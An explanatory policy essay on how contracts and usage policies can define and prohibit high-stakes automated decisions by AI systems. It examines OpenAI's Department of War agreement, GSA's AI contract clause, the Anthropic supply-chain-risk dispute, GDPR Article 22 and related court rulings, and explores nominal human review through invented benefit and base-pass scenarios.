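# How to define high-stakes automated decisions so that an AI contract can prohibit them

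## What the prohibition is meant to stop, and why its wording matters

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War*, an outline of the agreement it had reached the day before with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The agreement lets the Department run OpenAI's models on classified networks. The outline lists three "red lines". The Department and Anthropic, a rival company, had already quarrelled publicly over two of them, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The third, which was new, prohibits the use of OpenAI's technology for "high-stakes automated decisions (e.g. systems such as 'social credit')".

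A high-stakes decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as loss of income, liberty, legal status or life. Governments make many of these decisions, such as stopping a disability benefit, refusing a visa or putting someone on a no-fly list. A program that makes them by itself can repeat one mistake across thousands of people before anybody notices, and a person who loses a benefit may find no one who knows why it happened or has the power to undo it. The company that provides the AI system (the supplier) can try to prevent this by banning such decisions in its contract with the public body that uses the system (the customer agency). But the agency can then have an employee sign everything the program produces and truthfully say that a human decided.

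OpenAI's statement also includes what the company calls the relevant contract language, which is narrower than the red line. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not "to assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". This restriction applies only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy already requires such approval.

Suppose the Department loads the records of everyone its contractors employ into the model, which rates each person for trustworthiness. Anyone rated below a cut-off loses their base pass overnight, and with it their job, without anyone reviewing the ratings first. The red line plainly forbids this, because people lose their income, no human takes part, and a trustworthiness rating is probably about as close to "social credit" as a military employer would come. But if no statute, regulation or departmental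 policy requires a person to approve the withdrawal of a pass, the published ban does not cover the scheme, which is instead governed by "all lawful purposes". Some other law might still make the scheme illegal, but then that law would protect the employees and the ban would add nothing.

If departmental policy did require a person's approval, the ban would apply, but the Department could still keep its ratings. It could have a security officer click "approve" beside each name, then argue that the model has not "assumed" a decision that an officer made. Or it could repeal the policy so that the ban no longer applied.

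Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, analyzed the clause phrase by phrase and found that both halves, the one on weapons and the one on other decisions, set a constraint and then add an exception that removes most of it. They quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who pointed out that the Department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not achieve this. Even if OpenAI is right, the contractors' employees gain nothing in the first version of the case, because no rule existed at signing.

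The signed contract may contain more than the published excerpt. In a letter to Amnesty International of 12 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agreement includes the three red lines "in addition to" a prohibition on illegal use. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave a similar assurance in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these assurances. The Intercept obtained papers through a lawsuit, but the government had completely blacked out a section on "System Oversight". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the drafting allows any use the government deems legal. That is a fair reading of the published clause but a guess about the rest of the contract. If the contract does repeat the red line word for word, the fully automatic version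 of the base-pass scheme would breach it. Whether the version with the security officer would also breach it depends on what "automated" means, and OpenAI has published no contract definition of the word.

### How a contract term differs from a law, a policy and a filter

A usage prohibition is a contract term that forbids the customer from using an AI system for a stated purpose. A law against the same conduct would bind every agency, including those that buy from another supplier or build their own software, and the person harmed could often sue. A contract binds only the two parties that signed it, so the employee who lost a base pass usually cannot enforce it. The supplier largely decides what happens after a breach. OpenAI said in its February statement that it could terminate the agreement, while the letter to Amnesty refers, more mildly, to working with the Department "to remediate".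 The advantage of a contract is that it can forbid things the legislature has not yet forbidden or has chosen to allow.

Suppliers also publish general rules for all their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and list twelve such areas, among them migration, employment and essential government services. This is much broader than the clause in the Pentagon contract. But a supplier can change such a policy alone, whereas changing a contract term ordinarily requires both sides to agree. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in place in November 2025 covered "high-stakes decisions"; the current version covers "actions", which widens the rule to include transactions, submissions and other steps. A later revision could narrow it. The policy also lets OpenAI grant particular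 partners exceptions case by case, for example for national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

Technical safeguards can stop a use before it happens, whereas a contract term only gives the supplier grounds to complain afterwards. OpenAI's February statement describes a cloud-only deployment with classifiers (programs that sort requests and outputs and flag the forbidden ones) under the company's own control. Such safeguards still need the contract, because somebody has to define what the classifiers should look for and because the customer may bargain over the safeguards themselves. The Intercept obtained a document in which the Department sought models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Department both say that this was a draft and that the signed contract has no such phrase.

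### Three questions that Article 22 had to answer

European legislators faced the same problem of definition years earlier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the best-known legal rule on automated decisions. It shows what a drafter has to settle, though it is not part of the Pentagon contract. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU about credit scores, reproduces the text. Paragraph 1 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability, health or economic situation.

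So there are three conditions:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person, or effects of similar weight.

All three conditions must hold, so an organisation can avoid the rule by not meeting any one of them. The preamble to the regulation gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention".

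Paragraph 2 then lifts the right where a contract with the person makes the decision necessary, where the person explicitly consents, or where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. A private company can make only limited use of the third exception. A state can create the exception for itself by passing the law, and the preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which it might. This is a reason to be cautious about including that exception when borrowing Article 22's conditions for a contract with a government.

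The wording of Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the amendment. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft addressed automated processing again in its preamble. The member states settled their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), so the final text is not yet decided.

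A contract has to answer the same three questions, and OpenAI's red line happens to contain one word for each: "decisions", "automated" and "high-stakes".

The word "decisions" leaves unclear which steps in a process are covered. In a benefits agency, one model may flag a claimant, another program may rank the flagged claimants, and a caseworker may send the letter that stops the money. If only the letter counts as a decision, the supplier of the flagging model has no grounds to object. The credit agency in *OQ v Land Hessen* argued along similar lines that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions. OpenAI's own example of social credit suggests a broader reading, because a social credit system is above all a score, and the harm comes when other offices consult it. If the red line covers "social credit", it seems to cover at least some upstream outputs, meaning scores, flags,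 rankings or summaries that a system produces before the formal decision and that somebody uses in making it. The published clause contains no such example.

The word "automated" leaves open how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. Article 22 uses the strict term "solely", which on its face excludes any decision with a real human contribution from the rule. The published clause instead sets the threshold by whatever approval other rules happen to require.

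"High-stakes" is no easier to define. Detention clearly qualifies, but other cases depend on who is affected and how often. A fifty-dollar penalty is a nuisance to one household and a week's food to another. A flag that sends a traveller to secondary screening causes a twenty-minute delay, but the same traveller may be flagged on every trip for years. The published clause gives no standard for deciding such cases. Article 22 at least provides one that courts can interpret case by case, which is whether a decision has legal or comparably significant effects.

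### Ninety-six seconds a case

Prohibitions are most likely to fail on the question of human participation, as a second invented case shows. A benefits agency uses a model to find claimants who may no longer qualify. The model gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100, and the agency's rules say that nobody loses a benefit until an official approves it. The official sees a list of names with a score beside each and an approval button. The claimants' files are in another system. In an eight-hour day without a break, the official approves 300 terminations, spending 96 seconds on each. If the model is wrong about one person in twenty, fifteen people lose their income by mistake that day, even though an official approved every termination.

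This is nominal review, a human step that exists on paper but does not change outcomes in practice. It is nominal because the official sees only a score and could not spot a wrong one even with an hour for each name. Neither speed nor a low rate of corrections is enough to prove that a review is nominal. An official with the whole file on the screen might settle a simple case in a minute and a half, and a very accurate system would give a careful reviewer little to correct.

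Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, warns of systems with a "human in loop in name only" and gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets for attack. Personnel spent less than a minute on each target and described their own contribution as only "a stamp of approval".

Suppose the benefits agency had bought its model under each of the wordings OpenAI has published. Under the clause in the Pentagon contract, the 300 terminations are probably allowed, because the ban applies only where a rule requires a human to approve the decision, and a human did approve these. Under the general usage policy, the answer depends on whether pressing the button is "human review", a phrase the policy does not define. Under the red line, it depends in the same way on whether the decisions were "automated".

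Only the principles for national security work that OpenAI published in July 2026 deal with the official directly, and they describe nominal review quite well. They require human judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and they acknowledge that reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or lack the capacity to assess them. They rule out systems that by themselves make or trigger a decision bearing directly on a particular person's freedom, rights or legal status, such as automated denial of essential services. On any fair reading, the 300 terminations violate these principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the principles to the existing work with the Department of War and calls the red lines "consistent" with them. But the principles state what the company will and will not support, and the company can revise them.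 Nothing published shows that the Department has promised to meet them.

There are five main views about where a contract should draw the line, and they treat the official with the button differently.

- Follow existing law: the contract should forbid what the law already forbids, because legislatures and not companies should decide how a government makes its decisions, so the 300 terminations stand or fall by the statute book.
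- Ban decisions with no human: the contract should forbid only those decisions in which nobody takes part, a line that both sides can recognise, and one that the official's approval satisfies.
- Ban decisions without meaningful human involvement: a person must have the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, and the official lacks at least the information and the time.
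- Ban decisions the output largely determines: the contract should look at how far the score settles the result, whoever signs, and here it settles nearly everything.
- Ban named uses outright: the contract should list the decisions in which the system may play no part, and if benefit terminations are on the list, no amount of review makes them acceptable.

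## Let existing law set the limit

US military policy is that AI suppliers should accept any lawful use. The Department of War (2026) set this out in a strategy memo that Pete Hegseth, its secretary, signed on 9 January, seven weeks before the OpenAI agreement. Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to start putting standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general.

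The memo's main argument is the need for speed. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model does what people intend. This argument may persuade a general, but it gives a benefits agency little reason to want the same terms. A better argument, which works for both, starts from democracy.

### The case against private limits

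Suppose that after a flood a legislature tells the relief agency to let software approve or refuse emergency payments within the hour. The legislators know the software will wrongly refuse some families, but they accept this because the families can appeal and because making everyone wait three weeks for a caseworker would hurt more people. A supplier whose contract prohibits automated refusals would overturn that choice, and voters, who can remove the legislators if the scheme goes badly, cannot remove the supplier's board.

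Readers also won't always share the supplier's values. Someone who is glad when one company refuses to help with deportations might object when another refuses to help with factory inspections or tax audits. It is hard to state a principle that permits the first refusal and forbids the second, unless it is that the law decides.

Private limits also make a system harder to rely on. When Anthropic insisted on conditions, the administration accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a statement that Laperruque quotes. A unit that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will stay available. Hegseth's memo calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and for systems whose components the Department can swap. Even in peacetime, an agency that changed models that often would have to check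 every running project against each new list of forbidden uses, whereas with one legal standard it would only have to check once.

The last argument for relying on existing law is that courts interpret it. Judges have spent decades deciding what notice a person must get before losing a benefit, and their rulings are public. No court has said what OpenAI's "high-stakes automated decisions" means, and if a dispute over the phrase concerned a classified system, the public might never learn the outcome.

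These arguments apply strongly to a supplier that invents new rules after the sale or cuts off a system in use, but much less to a limit that the customer agency read and signed. A government that accepts a usage prohibition is exercising its own authority, and it can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. Only a handful of companies make the best models, so the government would have no real choice if all of them insisted on the same prohibition. This would be a serious objection if suppliers were acting together, but they currently offer different terms, and the government has had no trouble finding a supplier that will sell to it.

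### What the law already requires

An "any lawful use" term prohibits nothing that the law doesn't already prohibit. OpenAI's clause adds a little, because it turns some rules about human approval into promises to OpenAI. Outsiders often cannot sue an agency for ignoring its own internal policy, but OpenAI could end the contract. This helps only where a rule already requires a person's approval.

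For weapons, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and the clause cites the version dated 25 January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not help someone who loses a pass, a job or a pension.

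Some decisions about people do have a human decision-maker written into the law:

- **Deportation.** By statute, an immigration judge, who is a lawyer appointed by the Attorney General, conducts ordinary removal proceedings.
- **Detention.** The Supreme Court held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that after an arrest without a warrant, a judicial officer must find probable cause before the state can hold the person for long.

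Rules like these would be of some help to a civilian agency that copied OpenAI's clause. They would help the Department of War less, because it does not normally make either decision.

More often the law protects people by requiring certain procedures, without specifying whether a person or a machine must decide. Many federal civil servants are entitled to written notice, a chance to answer and written reasons before dismissal. The Privacy Act restricts computer matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records to find people who may not qualify for a benefit. The agency generally may not cut anyone off because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest the findings.

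If an official approved 300 benefit terminations in a day from a list of scores, and the scores came from a matching program, the terminations were probably illegal because nobody verified the information. The official's signature would not make them legal. Existing law therefore covers a case that a ban on decisions with no human in them would miss. But the matching rules may not apply if the model scored claimants from the agency's own files alone. Even where they do apply, OpenAI's clause might not cover the violation, because a duty to verify information is not quite a requirement of "approval by a human decisionmaker". The supplier would then have to argue from the words "all lawful purposes".

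The contractors' employees who lost their base passes are worse off. In 1961 the Supreme Court decided a nearly identical case, except that a human officer, not a computer, had made the decision. Rachel Brawner was a cook for a private company that ran a cafeteria at the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. The Navy took away her badge on security grounds and refused her a hearing. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* the Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution did not entitle her to one. The justices did not have to consider whether a program could make such a decision, but the case shows how little procedure the law may require when someone loses access to a base, even if they lose their job as a result.

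A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI. However, it exempts national security systems, and agencies can waive its requirements for particular uses. Other statutes and agency rules may also require a person's approval. A drafter who relies on existing law should attach to the contract a list of the laws and rules that bind the particular customer. Without one, the supplier and the agency may discover only after a breach that they had different rules in mind.

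Google reached an agreement with the Department in April 2026. According to press reports, it provides that the Department should not use Google's AI for certain listed purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control". This condition does not cover unlisted uses, but for listed ones it appears to apply whether or not another rule requires a human, which makes it broader than OpenAI's clause. However, the agreement also reportedly denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions. If the Department considers one security officer clicking through 300 names to be "appropriate" oversight, Google can object, but it is not clear what else it can do.

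### The government's own buyer backs away

Civilian agencies make far more decisions about benefits and immigration than the military, and many agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. Its first draft went about as far as the Department of War in letting existing law set the limit on how agencies use AI.

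That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract ran. It also required that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If an agency asked for a list of claimants to cut off and the model refused because of the supplier's own policy, the supplier would have been in breach, whereas a plain "any lawful use" term would still allow the refusal.

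The draft's standard terms would have overridden any prohibition in the supplier's own policies unless the parties agreed to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order. A supplier could therefore have negotiated a usage prohibition customer by customer.

Suppliers objected, and on 17 June GSA published a revision. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the replacement as a licence for the specific purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and for the commercially available features needed to fulfil it.

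The June wording limits a model's use to what the agency ordered, which is a different kind of limit from law or a usage prohibition. Suppose an agency orders a model to summarise claimants' letters. It could not use the model to score the same claimants for termination of benefits, even if that were legal, because scoring is outside the scope of the order. But if the order itself asks for a system that terminates benefits, the licence covers it. So the June wording guards against new uses of a system, but not against a harmful use that the agency planned from the start.

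Both drafts also required the supplier to give the government a means of human oversight, including a record of the steps between input and output. An official could use this record to spot a mistake. But the duty falls on the supplier, so an agency could leave the record unopened without breaching the clause.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reviews the changes since June and reports no return of the broad licence, so the narrower one probably survived. But the government gained a right to suspend use of a model "at any time", where the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems.

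The final clause also overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, with some exceptions, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters for any supplier that relies on its published rules. If an agency orders a system that stops benefits without the human review that OpenAI's general usage policy requires, the agency can argue that the licence covers whatever the order describes, so the policy conflicts with the licence and the clause overrides it. The supplier can answer that a rule about how to use a product does not conflict with a licence to use it. Nobody has tested either argument. A supplier that wants the prohibition to apply should write it into the order to avoid the conflict.

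GSA's retreat weakens the argument from reliability. If civilian government could not function without an "any lawful use" term, its central buyer would hardly have dropped the phrase after three months of complaints. GSA may only have given in to industry pressure, but suppliers were willing to fight over the term, and the government decided it could buy AI without it.

Officials might still put informal pressure on suppliers. The final clause calls for suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that this leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a supplier. Anex-Ries was talking about political content, not automated decisions, but a supplier that depends on government orders could feel the same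 pressure over either.

### What happened to the supplier that refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricts the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

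The Department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with mixed results. A district court blocked the Department's measures with a preliminary injunction in late March 2026, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

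The September ruling did not reverse the August one, because it concerned a different power. It also did not decide whether a supplier may ask for usage prohibitions or whether an "any lawful use" term is wise, but it does affect bargaining in practice. Under the democratic argument, a government may walk away from terms it dislikes. If the government had only walked away, Anthropic would have lost one customer. Because of the label, it also lost Pentagon work that other companies might have done with Claude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, calls the ruling "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors. A supplier that wants a strict clause on automated decisions now has to consider the risk of such a label as well as the lost sale.

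Civilian government has not followed the Pentagon. On 27 October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). So a supplier that refuses "any lawful use" can lose the military as a customer and still sell to the agencies that make most decisions about benefits.

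### When the law is silent, secret or changed

A defender of "any lawful use" can argue that legislators also make a choice when they leave something unregulated. If Congress has not required a person to approve the withdrawal of base passes, perhaps it thinks commanders should control access to their own bases. That argument is sometimes right. The flood-relief legislators made a real decision, and a supplier should respect it.

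But much of the law on official decisions was written before machines could make them. A statute that says "the Secretary shall determine" whether someone qualifies names a person because only people could make that decision when Congress wrote it. A court might read those words as requiring human approval, because the Secretary is human, or as letting the Secretary delegate the work to a program just as to a clerk. For these statutes, the argument that a supplier would be overruling an elected legislature is weak, because the legislature never considered the question and so did not decide it.

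Secrecy is a more direct problem, because the party that wants to use the system may also be the one that decides whether the use is legal. Laperruque notes that the Supreme Court required a warrant for electronic location tracking in 2018, but the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking it may buy Americans' data without one, and no independent court has ruled on the practice. Laperruque also cites the 2001 Justice Department memos that approved dragnet surveillance, which officials treated as law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound. A supplier bound to permit "any lawful use" in those years would have had little basis for objecting to the surveillance, and might not have known about it.

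Laperruque's examples come from surveillance, and they apply to some high-stakes decisions better than others. Someone who loses a disability benefit normally gets a letter and can appeal, so there is a fair chance that a judge will review a bad legal theory behind the decision. A secret watch list is harder to challenge, because a person on it may never learn why an airline turned them away. "Any lawful use" is therefore a much safer term for a benefits agency than for a security agency, but the government has insisted on it mainly for security agencies.

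The limit can also change. OpenAI's clause depends partly on "Department policy", which the Department was rewriting when it signed. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. It does not specify whether Directive 3000.09 is among the barriers, but the directive is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements.

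OpenAI's assurance that later changes will not loosen its contract may not cover high-stakes decisions, the third red line, because it mentions only "the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies as they exist today". OpenAI could argue that it does, since the contract clause refers to decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" as weapons. If those authorities stay fixed for weapons, they would also stay fixed for other decisions.

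That reading is possible but strained. The phrase refers back to "law, regulation, or Department policy", which has no date. The only dated rule in the published paragraph is Directive 3000.09, which appears in a separate sentence about testing weapons. If the Department later repealed a policy requiring an officer to approve the withdrawal of base passes, nothing in the published text would clearly keep that requirement in force. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a date and a list.

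Freezing the rules in this way is a problem for anyone who accepts the democratic argument. If Congress later allowed a program to decide a certain kind of claim, a contract that kept the old rules would still bar the agency from using the supplier's model for it. The supplier would be enforcing a limit that the elected legislature had removed, which is what "any lawful use" was supposed to prevent.

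A contract can avoid most of this by following statutes as Congress changes them but holding the agency to its own policies as they stood at signing. Congress could still change the limits, but the agency could not loosen them by issuing a memo. This would also fit the argument from accountability, since a vote in Congress is public and a waiver by an internal board may not be.

It would still not protect the contractors' employees, who never had such a rule. If the supplier wants to protect them, the contract has to set its own limit.

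## Ban only decisions in which no human takes part

The simplest limit a contract can set is a ban on decisions that a machine makes alone, which is the literal reading of "solely automated". The ban applies only if nobody acts between the model's output and its effect on a person. It covers the first version of the base-pass scheme, in which ratings cancelled passes overnight, so it protects people whom OpenAI's published clause leaves out.

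The main advantage of this definition is that two parties who distrust each other can both apply it. They only need to check whether the agency's software sends the model's output straight to the program that stops payments or holds it for a person. They do not have to agree on how long an official should spend on a file. This matters because a supplier's usual remedy is to end the agreement, and a company will hesitate to do that to a government if it can prove the breach only by arguing about what the contract's adjectives mean.

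Banning only decisions in which no human takes part also permits decision support. A caseworker with 400 pages of medical records to read may decide a disability claim better with a two-page summary and a list of conflicting documents. A ban on every output that affects the result would prohibit that summary. The agency might then give up the tool, or the caseworker might use it without telling anyone.

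Even an official who never disagrees with the model does some good, because reviewing cases takes a person time. Suppose the benefits agency's model lists 30,000 claimants to cut off and is wrong about one in twenty. Acting alone, it could cut off all of them overnight, including 1,500 by mistake. An official who approves 300 a day would need 100 working days to get through the list, and claimants will start to complain long before then. The official may also notice if a faulty update makes the list ten times longer than usual.

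### How "solely" got into European law

The rule began in France. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Its second article covered decisions that involve judging someone's behaviour, and was meant to stop institutions from judging people by a computer's profile of their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could not make such a profile the "sole basis" of a decision, and courts could not base a decision on one at all. The ban for courts applied even though a human judge decided the case, so the legislators apparently thought that a person's involvement was enough protection in a benefits office but not in a courtroom.

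The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the idea to all member states. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated evaluation of things like their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. In its first draft, in 1990, the European Commission explained that people should keep some influence over important decisions about them, and that institutions should not decide on the basis of a "data shadow" alone. In its amended draft of 1992, the Commission added a second worry, that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second worry fits poorly with the literal reading, because it concerns decisions in which a human does take part.

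The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced Article 15 of the directive with Article 22. The new article covers automated processing in general, including profiling, whereas Article 15 covered only the evaluation of personal aspects. Article 22 was also meant to prevent people from having to accept a machine's answer. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

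The best textual argument for the literal reading is the drafting history of Article 22. In March 2014 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have stopped organisations from basing significant profiling decisions "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final text has only "solely". Negotiators drop words for many reasons, but a court that applied Article 22 to every decision based mainly on automated processing would be restoring a word that the legislators had considered and left out.

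### What the courts accepted

Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew a similar line in January 2014, under the German law that implemented Article 15. A woman had lost the financing for a car after the credit agency SCHUFA gave out wrong information, and she wanted to know how it calculated her score. The court let SCHUFA keep its formula secret. It also held that a score leads to an automated decision only if the lender decides exclusively on the score, without any further check of the substance. If the score is merely one basis for a final decision that a person has yet to make, the rule does not apply. (The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of SCHUFA's scores in 2023.)

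The German judgment is weaker support than it first appears for counting an official's press of a button as human participation. The court asked for a check of the substance. German law at the time treated a decision as solely automated if no natural person had assessed its content, and an official who sees only a name and a number has not assessed it.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam district court ruled on Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious patterns, a specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. The court accepted this explanation and held that the decisions were not solely automated. On the same day, it ruled against Uber's competitor Ola, whose software deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid. No employee took part in those deductions, so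 Article 22 applied.

The Ola ruling shows that the literal line can protect people in practice, and that a court can apply it without much trouble. The Uber ruling is weaker support than it looks, partly because an appeal court disagreed with it in 2023. It also concerned two employees who had to agree after an investigation, which is, at least on paper, far more human involvement than one official clicking through a list. Neither the German nor the Dutch court had to decide whether a click was enough to count as human involvement.

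### The Digital Omnibus leaves the line where it is

The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22, part of the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, would keep the word "solely". It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when an organisation may make them, on the same three grounds as now. The main substantive change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

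EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal shifts Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* explains that the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling ended a long debate by confirming that Article 22 forbids these decisions in principle. The Commission's wording would still permit them "only" on the listed grounds, so a prohibition would remain, but with a wider exception for businesses. A benefits agency would gain little from the wider exception because it usually acts under a statute, not a contract with the claimant.

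The amendment may not survive. The member states' first compromise draft dropped it, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes in the position they agreed in October 2026, though a news summary could have left it out. Negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force as of early December 2026. Even if adopted, the Commission's amendment would not change how much a human must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22.

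### The same line in suppliers' own terms

AI developers have written similar limits into their licences and policies. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, published the OpenRAIL-M licence for models that anyone can download. The licence forbids "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights" or that creates or changes a binding obligation. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restriction in their own terms.

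Read literally, "fully" limits the restriction to decisions in which no human takes part. The restriction is also narrower than Article 22 in another way, because it covers legal rights and obligations but not other serious effects. Under the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling on the Navy cafeteria cook, a contractor's employee may have very little legal right to a base pass. A scheme that cancelled passes with no human involved might therefore comply with the licence, even if people lost their jobs as a result. A drafter who borrows the phrase should add loss of income and similar harms.

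Users of BigScience's licences are not always sure which decisions are prohibited. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telecoms company, treats the automatic approval or refusal of loans as prohibited. But it calls for internal review of a hiring tool in which the model recommends and a human decides, because whether the tool is allowed depends on how people use it. On a strictly literal reading, the restriction on automated decisions would not cover this tool, since a human makes the decision. The company may have been thinking of the licence's separate ban on discrimination.

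Of the large commercial suppliers, Google comes closest to banning only decisions in which no human takes part. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), still online in August 2026, bars automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in high-risk domains such as employment, insurance and social welfare. "Supervision" may require even less than a click, since a manager who watches a dashboard of daily totals arguably supervises the system without looking at any single case. Google Cloud's earlier *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* specified "appropriate human supervision", but the general policy omits "appropriate".

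OpenAI's wording varies between documents. The general policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without "human review", while OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, uses the phrase "human involvement". In its May letter to Amnesty, OpenAI described its policies as prohibiting automation without "appropriate human review", although the policy then in force did not contain the word "appropriate". That word matters in the benefits agency example, because the agency's official can claim to have reviewed 300 terminations but would find it much harder to show that the review was appropriate.

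Anthropic's policy now also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to recommendations in eleven areas, including the termination of public benefits and decisions on immigration status. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The 300 terminations would almost certainly violate this rule. Anthropic previously required human review only for outputs that reached consumers, so a list of scores that only an official saw might not have been covered. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) calls the new requirements a clarification, but they are a large change for a benefits agency.

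Anthropic's new *Usage Policy* also addresses the worry that strict rules will slow everything down. It does not require human review of a recommendation to grant or continue a public benefit if the recommendation is wholly favourable to the person and the law allows it. After a flood, a relief agency could let the model approve payments within the hour and have people review only refusals and partial awards. However, the company may tailor its restrictions for particular government customers, so readers cannot tell from the published text what any one agency has agreed to.

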